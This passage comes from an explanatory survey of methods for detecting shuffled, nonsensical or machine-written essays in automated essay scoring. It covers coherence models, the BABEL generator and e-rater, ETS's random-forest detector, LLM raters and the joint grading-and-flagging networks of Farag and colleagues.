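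*Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) builds on this idea by combining entities with the logical relations between sentences. Its test texts include TOEFL essays.

### One cut-off for all essays

All the accuracy figures so far are pairwise ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which an original scores higher than one of its own shuffles. Total pairwise ranking accuracy compares each original with every shuffle in the test set, including those of other essays. Take two essays with one shuffle each:

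| | Original | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Essay B | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Each original scores higher than its own shuffle, so pairwise ranking accuracy is 2 out of 2. But A's original scores lower than B's shuffle, so total pairwise ranking accuracy is 3 out of 4.

A grader receives only one version of each essay, with no original for comparison, and has to flag those that score below some cut-off. No cut-off works in this example. At 0.55 the grader misses B's shuffle, at 0.75 it flags A's honest essay, and at 0.65 it makes both mistakes. Total pairwise ranking accuracy is the better measure here because it is the chance that a randomly chosen original outscores a randomly chosen shuffle. If it is 1, a single cut-off can separate the two groups.

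Pairwise accuracy and total accuracy can differ widely. *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input* reports both for shuffled ASAP essays. A small network that scores three sentences at a time (described in a later section) had a pairwise accuracy of 94.6 percent but a total accuracy of 68.9 percent. The entity grid had 71.8 and 70.6 percent. The network is far better on pairwise accuracy, the usual measure, but slightly worse for a grader that uses a single cut-off.

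Even the total figures may be too optimistic, because the original essays all had high scores. Weak essays written in good faith probably have lower coherence scores, so a cut-off would flag them first.

A grader could also shuffle the submitted essay, say 20 times, and count how many of the shuffled versions the submission outscores. If pairwise accuracy is 94.6 percent, a good honest essay should outscore about 19 of the 20 on average. An essay that was already in random order is equivalent to one more shuffle, so it is equally likely to outscore any number from 0 to 20. Flagging every essay that outscores fewer than 17 would catch 17 out of 21 shuffled essays, or 81 percent. The 2018 study did not try this, so the false positive rate is unknown. The test would probably flag some honest essays made up of independent reasons, like the one on school uniforms, because the order of the reasons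 hardly matters.

### Does success on shuffled text carry over to real writing?

Random shuffles are easy to make, so researchers have used them to train and test coherence models. But a model trained this way may learn to recognise shuffling without learning much about coherence. Lai and Tetreault (2018), in *Discourse Coherence in the Wild*, objected that this work relied on well-formed news and artificial reordering, and collected real emails, forum posts and reviews instead.

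In *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models*, Farag, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) tested eight neural models on two-sentence openings of short stories. They had trained the models on shuffled news, where pairwise accuracy ranged from 74 to 97 percent. For the test, they either swapped the two sentences of an opening or replaced the second with an unrelated one, so that "Jasmine doesn't know how to play the guitar" was followed by "May thought her milk was no good".

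| | Sentences swapped | Second sentence replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models | 69–85% | 49–55% |
| Model that compares averaged BERT vectors | 75% | 71% |
| Two human annotators | not tested | 95% |

Seven of the eight models did about as well as chance on the replacements. Retraining the models' final layers on story openings raised those seven to only 51 to 69 percent, but it raised the eighth to 95 percent. The eighth model compares the average word vectors of neighbouring sentences, much as the cosine method does. An essay whose middle comes from another essay is damaged in the same way as the replacements, so a check trained only on shuffles may miss it. A relevance check is a better defence against such essays.

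Mohiuddin and colleagues found an even bigger gap when they trained five models on shuffled news and then tested them on pairs of human and machine translations of news articles. People in a small study agreed strongly that the human translations were more coherent. The models picked the human version 43 to 55 percent of the time, and the model that was best on shuffled news (93 percent) was the worst on translations. Retraining that model on translations raised its accuracy on them to 77 percent.

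The translation test shows that a score learned from shuffles is not a general measure of coherence, but it doesn't show that the score fails on disordered essays. As Mohiuddin and colleagues point out, machine translation systems mostly work one sentence at a time, so both versions have their sentences in the same order.

In another test, closer to what a student might do, they reordered only three neighbouring sentences in articles of more than ten sentences. The five models ranked the original above the reordered version between 54 and 67 percent of the time. With three such groups reordered, the best model reached 81 percent. A student who moves a few sentences is therefore much harder to catch than one who shuffles everything, though the essay is also less damaged.

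Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, made the objection from the other direction. They trained RoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder, to recognise shuffled news. It reached 97.8 percent within ten minutes, and they argue that a model can do this by learning signs of shuffling instead of coherence. They propose testing only models that have never trained on shuffled text. A language model such as GPT-2 can take this test because it gives every text a probability:

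log P(text) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …

One check compares a text with a shuffled copy. For each version, it adds up the log probability of every word given all the words before it, then labels the version with the lower total as shuffled. With a medium-sized GPT-2, this check was right for 91 percent of news articles, 99 percent of legislative bills and 89 percent of stories from the online forum Reddit.

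One reply is that the earlier models were too weak. *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin, 2021) trained XLNet, a larger pre-trained network, only on shuffled news and compared it with the earlier model that had done best on that task.

| Test | Earlier model | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled news | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| News with one sentence from another article | 67.2% | 93.4% |
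| Wikipedia with one sentence from another article | 56.0% | 72.0% |
| Short stories with an implausible ending | 49.4% | 74.6% |
| Summaries that people had rated for coherence | 46.3% | 67.2% |

Jwalapuram and colleagues trained XLNet on five shuffles of each article at a time, choosing the ones hardest for the model. A simpler version trained on one random shuffle at a time came within three points on every test in the table, so most of the improvement came from the stronger network. Training on shuffles can teach a capable model something more general. But the gains are largest on news, and the last three results in the table are still far from reliable.

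*A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023) instead proposes training on several coherence tasks together. This improved predictions of human coherence scores, but training on unrelated tasks, such as translation and finding names, hardly helped.

How much the dispute matters depends on what the score is for. Learning the signs of shuffling is enough for a grader that only has to flag randomly shuffled essays. But a score that counts towards the mark, or is used to advise students on organisation, has to work on essays that are disordered because the writer lost track of the argument, and none of these tests used such essays.

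### Language models as coherence raters

A language model can also rate coherence directly from a rubric. *Automated Evaluation of Written Discourse Coherence Using GPT-4* (Naismith, Mulcaire and Burstein, 2023) tested this on 500 five-minute responses from the Duolingo English Test. Four experts rated the responses for coherence from 1 to 6. On 80 responses that two experts rated independently, their agreement (QWK) was 0.93. GPT-4 received the rubric, the question, the response and six rated examples.

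| Rater | QWK with experts |
|---|---|
| Word overlap and similarity between sentences | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, rating only | 0.78 |
| GPT-4, rating then reasons | 0.81 |
| GPT-4, reasons then rating | 0.82 |

GPT-4 clearly did better than the older measures, which included the similarity of neighbouring sentences. But the responses came in roughly equal numbers from every level of English, from beginner to proficient, and coherence probably rises with general ability. A rater could therefore agree well with the experts by judging the quality of the English rather than its coherence. GPT-4 may have done this to some extent, since its explanations mentioned spelling in 43 percent of the cases where it disagreed with the experts and in 30 percent of those where it agreed. Naismith and colleagues did not test shuffled responses.

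Later results are less encouraging. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked 67 university essays on criteria that included coherence. Their QWK with human marks was between −0.04 and 0.02, no better than chance. The models agreed with each other somewhat more about coherence, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. University essays probably vary less in quality than a mix of responses from beginners and proficient speakers, which makes a high QWK harder to reach, but that alone is unlikely to explain the drop from 0.82 to about zero.

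The wording of the instructions given to a model judge also affects its scores. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that measures this effect, found it largest for coherence and smallest for relevance, and calls a single coherence score unreliable. Converting the five-point ratings to either coherent (4 or 5) or incoherent (3 or below) removed 58.6 percent of the effect on coherence. This helps a flag, which needs only a yes or no, but a tester should still repeat the check with several wordings.

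Another option is to use the model's word probabilities, as Laban and colleagues did. Sunny, Gupta and Sreekumar (2025), in *Context is Enough*, calculated how surprising each sentence of an essay is, given the topic and everything before it:

surprise(s) = −[log P(w₁ | topic, earlier sentences) + log P(w₂ | topic, earlier sentences, w₁) + …] / number of words in s

One study measured how surprising each token was given the earlier sentences, then averaged this over all the sentences in an essay. It compared the result with human marks for organisation on 3,583 ASAP essays and for cohesion on 6,483 essays by English learners. The measure predicted the marks better when it included the earlier sentences, so the context adds information. Used alone, it did worse than asking Llama 3.1 for a mark, which gave a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.49 for organisation and 0.36 for cohesion. Ten simple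 features, such as word and sentence counts, did better than Llama, and adding the surprise measure to them improved the result further.

Sunny and colleagues acknowledge that their measure improved predictions of every trait, not just organisation and cohesion, so it may partly reflect general writing quality. They also did not shuffle any essays.

In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of sentence order with recent models, using web text, encyclopedia articles and forum posts instead of essays. They damaged 500 passages of 100 to 400 words in nine ways, including shuffling the sentences. For comparison, they also paraphrased the original passages without changing their meaning. Their method places each passage in an instruction that mentions its coherence and the ordering of its ideas, records the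 vector that the language model computes at the last token, and measures how far a set of these vectors lies from those of ordinary human text. The figures below are in standard deviations between samples of human text.

| Measure | Sentences shuffled | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings (MiniLM) | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Predictability under GPT-2 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters | 358 | 6.0 |
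| The same method, distilled model with 0.8 billion parameters | 173 | 2.5 |

The MiniLM embeddings did not change when the sentences were shuffled, so a relevance check built on embeddings like these cannot also check coherence. The vectors from the larger language models changed greatly, which shows that these models represent sentence order.

GPT-2's predictions changed only modestly, although Laban and colleagues had used them to identify about nine in ten shuffled texts. Their method probably worked because they compared each text with a shuffled version of itself, which contains the same words. Across different texts, sentence order has a small effect compared with topic and vocabulary. Pairwise and total ranking accuracy differ for the same reason.

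Liu and colleagues' method compares whole sets of texts, so it doesn't score individual essays, and their results don't show how many essays a cut-off would catch. The most direct evidence on how model raters mark shuffled essays is still the 2024 experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 Turbo and three other models lowered their overall marks by less than half a point.

### Why moved paragraphs are harder to detect

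Most of these methods mainly check neighbouring sentences, and moving whole paragraphs leaves most neighbours together. In the 20-sentence, five-paragraph essay from the second section, shuffling the sentences breaks about 18 of the 19 neighbouring pairs, but shuffling the paragraphs breaks only about three.

Suppose adjacent sentences in an essay have an average cosine of 0.6, and other pairs from the same essay average 0.4. The original scores 0.6. Shuffling the sentences lowers the score to 0.41, but shuffling the paragraphs lowers it only to 0.57. Honest essays easily differ from each other by more than 0.03, so no cut-off could reliably separate the original from the version with shuffled paragraphs. The real drop from shuffling paragraphs is probably even smaller, because the last sentence of one paragraph and the first of the next are often not very similar in the original.

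Laban and colleagues tested the effect of block size by cutting texts into blocks of one to five sentences, shuffling the blocks and asking which version was the original. The texts had at most 20 sentences, so a text cut into five-sentence blocks had no more than four to shuffle.

| Sentences per block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, news | 97.5% | 94.5% | 93.0% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
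| GPT-2, news | 95.3% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| GPT-2, legislative bills | 98.7% | 98.0% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2, Reddit stories | 89.5% | 76.9% | 66.1% | 59.1% | 53.8% |

People took about 40 percent longer with the larger blocks but were almost as accurate. GPT-2 became less accurate on every kind of text, and its accuracy on the Reddit stories was close to chance. Ordinary people wrote those stories informally, so they are probably the closest of the three to student essays. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and newer models may do much better.

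These blocks were cut after every fifth sentence, which often split a real paragraph and separated sentences that depend on each other. Moving whole paragraphs would keep those sentences together and could be even harder to detect. But paragraphs in student essays often begin with "Firstly" or "In conclusion", which makes a misplaced one easier to spot. The DeBERTa scorer that Ravindran and Choi tested made little use of such clues, since its scores hardly changed when they scrambled the text between line breaks.

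A check for moved paragraphs has to consider the whole essay. Barzilay and Lapata included one such model in their comparison. It learns the usual order of topics in a certain kind of text, for instance that an earthquake report gives the location and strength before the damage. It was right for 88.0 percent of the earthquake pairs, about the same as the entity grid, but for only 75.8 percent of the accident pairs, because accident reports follow a less regular pattern. When it was trained on earthquakes and tested on accidents, its accuracy fell to 31.7 percent.

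Student essays begin and end in regular ways, so a similar model might detect a conclusion that appears second. It would have less evidence of shuffling in the middle, where the paragraphs are often separate reasons that work in any order.

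## Detecting fluent nonsense

Checks for misplaced sentences assume that the sentences would make sense in some order. No order would make a BABEL essay coherent, and most of its sentences mean nothing even on their own, so testers need other ways to detect these essays.

### BABEL and the graders it fooled

Les Perelman, who spent 35 years at MIT and died in November 2025, was known for his fierce criticism of machine grading (Whitacre, 2026, *Les Perelman, expert in writing assessment and champion of writing education*). When he fooled automated graders with his own essays, their defenders replied that an expert writer could do this but a student could not. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman recounts testing this reply by having a computer, which he considered less intelligent than any student, write the essays. He reasoned that if the graders gave high marks to gibberish, then whatever they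 measured was not essential to communication, and students could learn to write the same way.

Les Perelman built BABEL (the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator) in 2014 with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard. They finished it in four weeks, meeting once a week. The user enters one to three keywords, and the program generates grammatical sentences full of long, rare words. NEPC, an education policy centre, quotes a sentence generated from the keyword "privacy": "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." The whole essay scored 5.4 out of 6. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* identifies the grader as MY Access!, a writing-practice program that uses the same scoring technology as the second reader of the GMAT business school test.

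Perelman reports high scores from all four graders the group could access: e-rater, LightSide, MY Access! and EASE. They could not test Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor. A Pearson vice-president had refused a similar request in 2012 because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

His detailed figures are for e-rater, which he reached by paying for practice versions of the GRE. BABEL's normal output was about 500 words. For longer essays, he generated two from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs at random. Grouping his 38 scored essays by length gives this picture:

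| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 899 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 900 to 999 | 26 | 0 | 11 | 15 |

Length seems to account for much of the difference between a 4 and a 6, though this is based on only five short essays. Even 500 words of nonsense earned a 4, which in the GRE rubric means a competent analysis. E-rater rejected another essay, warning that it was too long at 1,071 words.

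Neural scorers also overrated BABEL essays. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), the recurrent network SkipFlow gave one such essay 22 points out of 30, and a memory network gave it 18.

### A larger test at ETS

Cahill and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with five writing tasks from three high-stakes tests. They randomly picked 20 prompts per task, chose keywords for each prompt by hand, and had BABEL generate at least 1,000 essays per prompt. They report a total of 106,239 essays, but their counts for the five tasks add up to 109,211.

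The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5 and flagged none of them. The 2016 version, which added features for grammaticality, source use and coherence, gave lower scores on three of the tasks. The last column gives Perelman's reading of the published chart of those scores.

| Task | What the writer has to do | Scores from the 2016 version |
|---|---|---|
| A, graduate admission | Take a position on a topic | Mostly 4, the rest 3 |
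| B, graduate admission | Evaluate a short argument | Mostly 3, the rest 4 |
| C, teacher training | Support a position with reasons and examples | About 75% scored 5 |
| D, English proficiency | Give an opinion on a topic | Mostly 4 |
| E, English proficiency | Summarise and compare two sources | Almost all 5 |

Task E is the only one on which e-rater measures how well an essay uses its sources, yet nonsense that used none still got a 5. In the live tests, a human would normally mark these essays too, and e-rater's score would not count if it was far from the human's.

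### Why a linear formula overrates nonsense

To see how BABEL essays differ from real ones, Cahill and colleagues compared them with about 97,000 honest essays on the same prompts. They chose honest essays with a similar spread of e-rater scores, so the two groups looked alike to the formula. For each feature, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

K–S = the largest value of |B(x) − H(x)| for any x

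B(x) is the share of BABEL essays with a feature value of x or less, and H(x) is the same share for honest essays. The statistic is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap.

| E-rater feature | K–S, lowest and highest of the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Rarity of vocabulary | 1.00 |
| Grammaticality | 0.97–1.00 |
| Word length | 0.97–0.99 |
| Word combinations and prepositions | 0.93–0.99 |
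| Discourse coherence | 0.22–0.88 |
| Organization | 0.39–0.77 |
| Mechanics, such as spelling | 0.21–0.37 |

Almost no honest essay uses vocabulary as unusual as BABEL's. The coherence feature is much less effective at separating BABEL essays from honest ones, although one might expect it to react most strongly to nonsense.

Cahill and colleagues suggest that e-rater gives high scores to these essays because its formula uses only the values of the features and ignores how common those values are. Here is an invented example with three features, measured in standard deviations from the average honest essay:

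| | Weight | Good honest essay | BABEL essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity of vocabulary | 0.3 | 1 | 5 |
| Word length | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
| Organization | 0.6 | 1 | −1 |
| Score (3 plus the weighted sum) | | 4.2 | 5.1 |

The BABEL essay is less well organised but scores almost a point higher. No essay used to fit the regression had a vocabulary value of 5, so the formula scores such an essay by extending the fitted line beyond the data. A scorer made of decision trees would limit the increase, because it gives the same credit to every value above its highest threshold, but the BABEL essay would still receive that credit.

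This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The K–S statistic doesn't show the direction of a difference, so some of the extreme features may have lowered the scores. Grammaticality is a likely candidate, since e-rater measures it partly by how probable the word sequences are, and the version that added it gave lower scores.

### A detector built from e-rater's features

Feature values that no genuine essay has are easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees each fitted to a random sample of the data. Each tree applies a series of thresholds to the e-rater features and classifies the essay as BABEL or genuine, and the forest outputs the majority classification.

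They trained it on 165,070 essays and tested it on another 41,260, of which 21,851 were from BABEL and 19,409 were genuine. It made no errors, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the training and test essays came from the same generator and the same 100 prompts. Vocabulary had a K–S of 1.00 on every task, so a cutoff on that feature alone would probably have done nearly as well.

The more useful test used 434,656 essays that real test takers wrote on 581 prompts. It produced 90 flags across the five tasks, or about one essay in 4,800. The abstract's figure of 76 covers task E alone.

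| Human mark | A | B | C | D | E | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or 0 (not scorable) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 48 | 58 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 76 | 90 |
| Essays checked | 70,874 | 71,023 | 10,749 | 142,888 | 139,122 | 434,656 |

Presumably none of these writers used BABEL, so all 90 flags are technically false positives. They do little harm if a human then reads the essay, since human raters gave these essays very low marks or none. Where no human is available, as in online practice, Cahill and colleagues suggest reporting a score of 0. That would have lowered the scores of 32 of the 90 writers from 1 or 2 to 0.

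The one published example of a flagged essay is full of misspellings and odd word choices. It calls the reading passage "the perusing entry", as if someone had replaced the words of a copied text with synonyms. If so, the detector can sometimes catch a trick that students do use. But nobody searched the unflagged essays for nonsense, so the test measured the detector's false positive rate but not its recall.

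ETS received a patent on the method, with Cahill and colleagues as the inventors, in December 2023.

### Average relatedness of all pairs of words

The forest detects BABEL's style. Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general method that measures lexical cohesion directly. They point out that BABEL's sentence "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" makes no more sense with "rowdy" and "greed" in place of the rare words, because its words are still unrelated to each other.

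The method has three steps:

1. Remove numbers and 54 very common words, such as "the" and "would".
2. Look up a vector of 300 numbers for each remaining word. The vectors come from word2vec, a program trained here on 100 billion words of news.
3. Calculate the cosine for every pair of words in the essay, not just neighbours, and take the average.

For n words, that is

cohesion = (sum of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

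| Task | BABEL, mean | Honest, mean | Honest, standard deviation | K–S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.096 | 0.126 | 0.014 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.092 | 0.114 | 0.011 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.095 | 0.135 | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| D | 0.093 | 0.132 | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| E | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.011 | 0.60 |

The standard deviation of the BABEL essays is only 0.003 on every task. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, a cutoff of 0.099 would catch about 98 percent of BABEL essays on both tasks D and E. It would wrongly flag about 2 percent of honest essays on task D, but about 36 percent on task E. Cahill and colleagues don't explain why honest summaries score so low. One possible reason is that the summaries mix the technical vocabulary of the sources with words about the task, such as "professor" and "passage".

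Even a 2 percent flag rate would be far too high for a large test. On the 142,888 real essays from task D, it would mean almost 3,000 flags, compared with 12 from the forest. Cahill and colleagues suggest adding cohesion to the forest as another feature, which seems better than giving it its own cutoff.

Shuffling has no effect on this measure. Suppose that each sentence of the car essay had only one content word, with the vectors used for its sentences in the previous section: (4, 3), (0, 5), (3, 4) and (5, 0). The six pairs have cosines of 0.60, 0.96, 0.80, 0.80, 0 and 0.60, which average 0.63. The order 3, 1, 4, 2 has the same six pairs and therefore the same average, whereas the average over neighbours fell from 0.67 to 0.59. The same is true of any text. If uᵢ is the vector of word i scaled to length 1, then

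cohesion = (|u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ|² − n) / (n(n − 1))

and the sum of the vectors is the same in any order. A grader that has to catch both nonsense and permuted essays therefore needs an order-sensitive coherence measure as well.

### What the detector proves

Perelman replied in 2020 that the detector is "a solution in search of a problem". No student can run BABEL in an exam room, and he built it to expose what graders fail to measure, not to help anyone cheat. In his view, the detector solves only a public relations problem. It almost certainly won't catch students who apply BABEL's methods themselves by padding their essays and memorising long, rare words. He expects teachers to train students to do this if machines mark important tests. He also points out that the 2016 version still gives the flagged essays moderate to high scores.

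Cahill and colleagues concede much of this. They call BABEL an extreme example, say a student is unlikely to produce such text in a test, and expect essays with only some nonsense to be harder to identify.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. One is whether a BABEL essay can get a good mark. The detector prevents this, which matters most for practice tests like those Perelman used, where no human reads the essay. The other is whether e-rater's score reflects meaning. The detector is irrelevant to that, because flagging an essay doesn't change the scoring formula. Perelman has the better argument here, and the ETS figures support him, since nonsense scored 5 on a test of English.

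Perelman's prediction about students has less support. An essay by a coached student would have some rare words and some padding, while BABEL's essays have extreme amounts of both. Cahill and colleagues cite an ETS experiment from 2014 that replaced up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 percent of e-rater's scores stayed the same. Perelman fairly objects that 5 percent is only 10 words in a 200-word essay, but he has no figures for larger amounts in student essays either.

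The best evidence that coaching works comes from essays written in mainland China, which e-rater scored more than half a point above human raters on one GRE task. ETS researchers suggested that some of these writers had memorised long passages. Such passages are grammatical and make sense, so neither of the two checks would flag them. They could also have had more effect on final scores by 2020. Only human scores counted under the earlier rules, but by then ETS's website, as Perelman quotes it, said that the GRE score was the average of the human and e-rater scores if the two closely agreed.

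### Essays that are partly nonsense

A student is more likely to add a few empty, impressive sentences to a real essay than to write gibberish throughout. There is very little evidence on how graders treat such essays. The radio station KENW (2012) reported that e-rater gave a 6 to a 716-word essay that Perelman had padded with more than a dozen nonsensical sentences, and a 5 to a well-argued essay of 567 words. This is only one pair of essays, and the padded one was longer. Kabra and colleagues found that adding unrelated text can raise a score, but the sentences they added made sense by themselves.

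The cohesion figures give a rough idea of how hard partial nonsense would be to detect. Suppose that a share p of an essay's content words is nonsense, and that any pair with a nonsense word in it is as unrelated as a pair from BABEL. Only (1 − p)² of the pairs then keep the normal relatedness, so on task D

expected cohesion = 0.093 + (0.132 − 0.093) × (1 − p)²

| Share of nonsense | Expected cohesion | Honest essays that score as low or lower |
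|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 32% |
| 25% | 0.115 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.103 | 3% |
| 100% | 0.093 | under 1% |

A cutoff low enough to flag almost no genuine essays would miss most essays that are a quarter nonsense. The random forest may have the same problem because e-rater's vocabulary feature, judging by its name, is a median, and a few strange sentences barely change a median.

Cahill and colleagues propose checking each sentence for verbs that don't make sense with their subjects or objects, as in "Gravity catalyzes brains", from one of Perelman's essays. This check would not depend on how much of the essay is nonsense, but the researchers did not build it.

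A large language model could in principle detect fluent nonsense too, but the evidence so far is thin. In the Curmudgucation blog post *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, the blogger asked the free version of ChatGPT to evaluate BABEL paragraphs. ChatGPT correctly noted that many of the words didn't fit together, and called one passage "semantically unstable". But it also praised the ambition of the nonsense and rewrote it into plausible sentences. The blogger did not ask for a mark or whether the text was nonsense, and either request might have produced a better result.

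*Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) reports results for cruder damage. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rated answers 82.9 on average, but only 32.9 after the organisers shuffled the words or swapped in unrelated material. The damaged answers' ratings had a standard deviation of 40, so some must still have scored well. When the organisers altered the questions instead, GPT-4.1 nano's average rating fell from 65.5 to 26.4, but the average from Mistral 7B, an older model, fell only from 62.5 to 57.7. Shuffled words are much easier to spot than fluent nonsense, and no study appears to have had a current model mark BABEL essays against an essay rubric.

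### Essays written by language models

Anyone who wants a program to write an essay today would use a language model, and its output makes sense. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten models from 2023 and 2024 write 200 essays each on two GRE prompts. The essays were scored by e-rater and by professional GRE raters who did not know that a machine had written any of them.

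| Model | Human mean | E-rater mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama, 13B (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater overrated the essays of all ten models. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to nearly faultless language with little substance. The original Llama is the closest to BABEL in its effect. Humans gave 1.5 percent of its essays a 4 or more, while e-rater gave 78.5 percent of them a 4 or more. For the better models, the gap between e-rater and human scores is well under a point, and the human scores are good. The problem with those essays is that the student didn't write them, and detecting that needs a different check from detecting nonsense.

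BABEL's nonsense and chatbot essays probably differ from honest writing in opposite directions. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Human essays had much higher perplexity than machine-written ones. BABEL's random combinations of rare words should be even harder to predict, so a check that flags only unusually high or only unusually low perplexity would miss one of the two.

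Detectors of machine-written essays also go out of date. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, trained a separate detector on the perplexity of essays from each of several GPT models. Detectors trained on GPT-4 and closely related models worked well on essays from any of that group but poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5. A detector trained on essays from all the models worked well on each of them, though even GPT-5 is now an old model.

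Essays that mix human and machine writing are much harder to detect, and Hao knows of no generally applicable method that identifies them reliably. If a test has a small, fixed set of prompts, its developers can generate a large pool of machine-written essays for each prompt, perhaps 200, and look for long overlaps with a student's essay.

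## Training one system to grade and to flag

The checks described so far run separately from the grader. A developer can also build detection into the grader, so that one system marks the essay and checks whether the mark is reliable. The developer then has to choose whether a suspicious essay gets a lower mark or keeps its mark and gets a flag.

Lowering the mark needs no staff, and the system can take off only some of the points when only the middle of an essay is irrelevant. But if it misjudges an honest essay, the student loses marks and nobody finds out why. A flag leaves the mark unchanged until a person has read the essay, but that reader has to be paid. Walsh and Ivan's scorer already marks off-topic answers down, but some still got more than the minimum, so they want a flag as well. The test's owner could then give these answers a fixed score or tell decision-makers about the problem.

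A third option is to flag the essay and automatically give it a zero. Two of the three systems below did this in their tests.

### A coherence network beside the grader

Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018), in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, combined two networks. One is Taghipour and Ng's recurrent scorer, which averages its states over all the words. The other scores coherence in four steps:

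1. A recurrent network reads each sentence word by word. Its state after the last word, a list of 100 numbers, is the sentence's vector.
2. A window of three sentences moves through the essay one sentence at a time, so an essay of n sentences has n − 2 windows.
3. The network joins the three vectors of each window end to end and turns them into a score from 0 to 1.
4. The average of the window scores is the coherence score.

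In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

vⱼ = tanh(W · [sⱼ; sⱼ₊₁; sⱼ₊₂])

yⱼ = sigmoid(V · vⱼ)

coherence = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ₋₂) / (n − 2)

Here sⱼ is the vector of sentence j, and the network learns the weights W and V. The tanh function maps numbers to between −1 and 1, and the sigmoid maps them to between 0 and 1.

To train this network on its own, the researchers labelled every window of an original essay 1 and every window of a shuffled essay 0. Training reduces the average of

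loss = −[t log y + (1 − t) log(1 − y)]

where t is the label and y the window's score. A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the window comes from an original essay and 2.30 if it comes from a shuffled one.

The four-sentence car essay has two windows, sentences 1–2–3 and 2–3–4. Suppose they score 0.9 and 0.7, an average of 0.80. If the sentences are shuffled into the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the windows become 3–1–4 and 1–4–2, which might score 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.15. Reversing an essay can also change its score, because W has separate weights for the first, second and third sentence of a window. The average cosine between neighbouring sentences stays the same when an essay is reversed.

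An earlier version of the window method multiplied the window scores. Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe switched to the average because, with multiplication, a single window score near 0 brings the whole essay's score close to 0. Multiplying also gives longer essays lower scores. If every window scores 0.9, the product is 0.59 for five windows and 0.12 for twenty. This doesn't matter when the program compares an essay with its own shuffles, which have the same length, and on that test multiplying did as well as averaging (0.948 and 0.946). When the program compared essays with the shuffles of all essays, multiplying scored 0.620 and averaging 0.689.

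### Training the two networks together

The joint system trains both networks at once on ordinary ASAP essays and shuffled copies of high-scoring ones, with all marks converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The networks share word vectors but have different targets.

| Training essay | Target for the essay score | Target for the coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Human mark | Human mark |
| Shuffled | Human mark of the original | 0 |

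Using the human mark as the coherence target assumes that better essays are more coherent, which is roughly true. The unusual choice in the second row trains the scorer to ignore shuffling, so that only the coherence network reacts to it. If an essay's score exceeds its coherence score by more than a threshold, the system flags the essay and gives it a final score of 0. The threshold is the average gap between the two scores among shuffled essays that the researchers set aside for tuning.

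Here is an invented example with a threshold of 0.60:

| Essay | Essay score | Coherence score | Gap | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, honest | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| The same essay, shuffled | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0 (flagged) |
| Weak, honest | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Middling, shuffled | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

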